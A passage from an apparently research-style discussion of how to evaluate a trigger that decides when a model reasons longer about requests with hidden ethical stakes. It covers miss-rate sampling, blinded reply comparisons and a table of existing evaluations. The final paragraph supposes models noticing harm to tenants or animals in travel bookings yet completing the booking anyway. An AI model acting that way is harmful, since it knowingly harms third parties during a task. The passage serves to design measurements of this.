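The results should reflect how rare hard requests are in ordinary use, but this rarity means experts must label many requests to count the misses. Suppose a trigger flags 1,500 of 10,000 requests. Experts could label all of these, plus a random 1,000 of the 8,500 it didn't flag. If they find four hard requests among the 1,000, the best estimate is that the trigger missed 34 in total. Because this estimate is based on only four requests, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 87. The researchers could narrow it by labelling more unflagged requests, especially spreadsheet tasks and others where harm to third parties is easy to overlook.

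Finally, the test has to measure whether the extra reasoning helped. The model would answer every selected request twice, flagged or not, once with little reasoning and once with a lot. Experts would then compare the two replies, which would be of similar length, without knowing which was which. About 200 pairs would usually be enough to detect a 60–40 preference for the longer reasoning. If the benefit were no greater for flagged requests than for the others, the trigger would be no better than flagging requests at random. A third reply, written after only a brief check, would show whether the long reasoning was necessary.

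Existing evaluations each provide part of this.

| Evaluation | Requests | Borderline cases | Does the model or detector have to notice the issue unprompted? | Effect of longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues' stakes probe | Real and synthetic text | Removed | Yes | Not measured |
| MORPH-1K | Cases written by a model | Clear examples preferred | No | Not measured |
| Brazilek and colleagues | Invented travel bookings | Some contested practices | Yes | Not measured |
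| Madur's comparison of thinking modes | Moral scenarios | Included | No | Changes in verdict, but not in quality |

The travel study would be the easiest to extend. Researchers could run the same bookings at several levels of reasoning effort and count how often each model mentions the animals before it pays. If more reasoning led to more mentions but the same bookings, the models would be noticing the problem and booking anyway. If the mentions didn't increase, longer thinking alone would not be helping the models notice the problem, and a trigger that only added reasoning would do little for the tenants.
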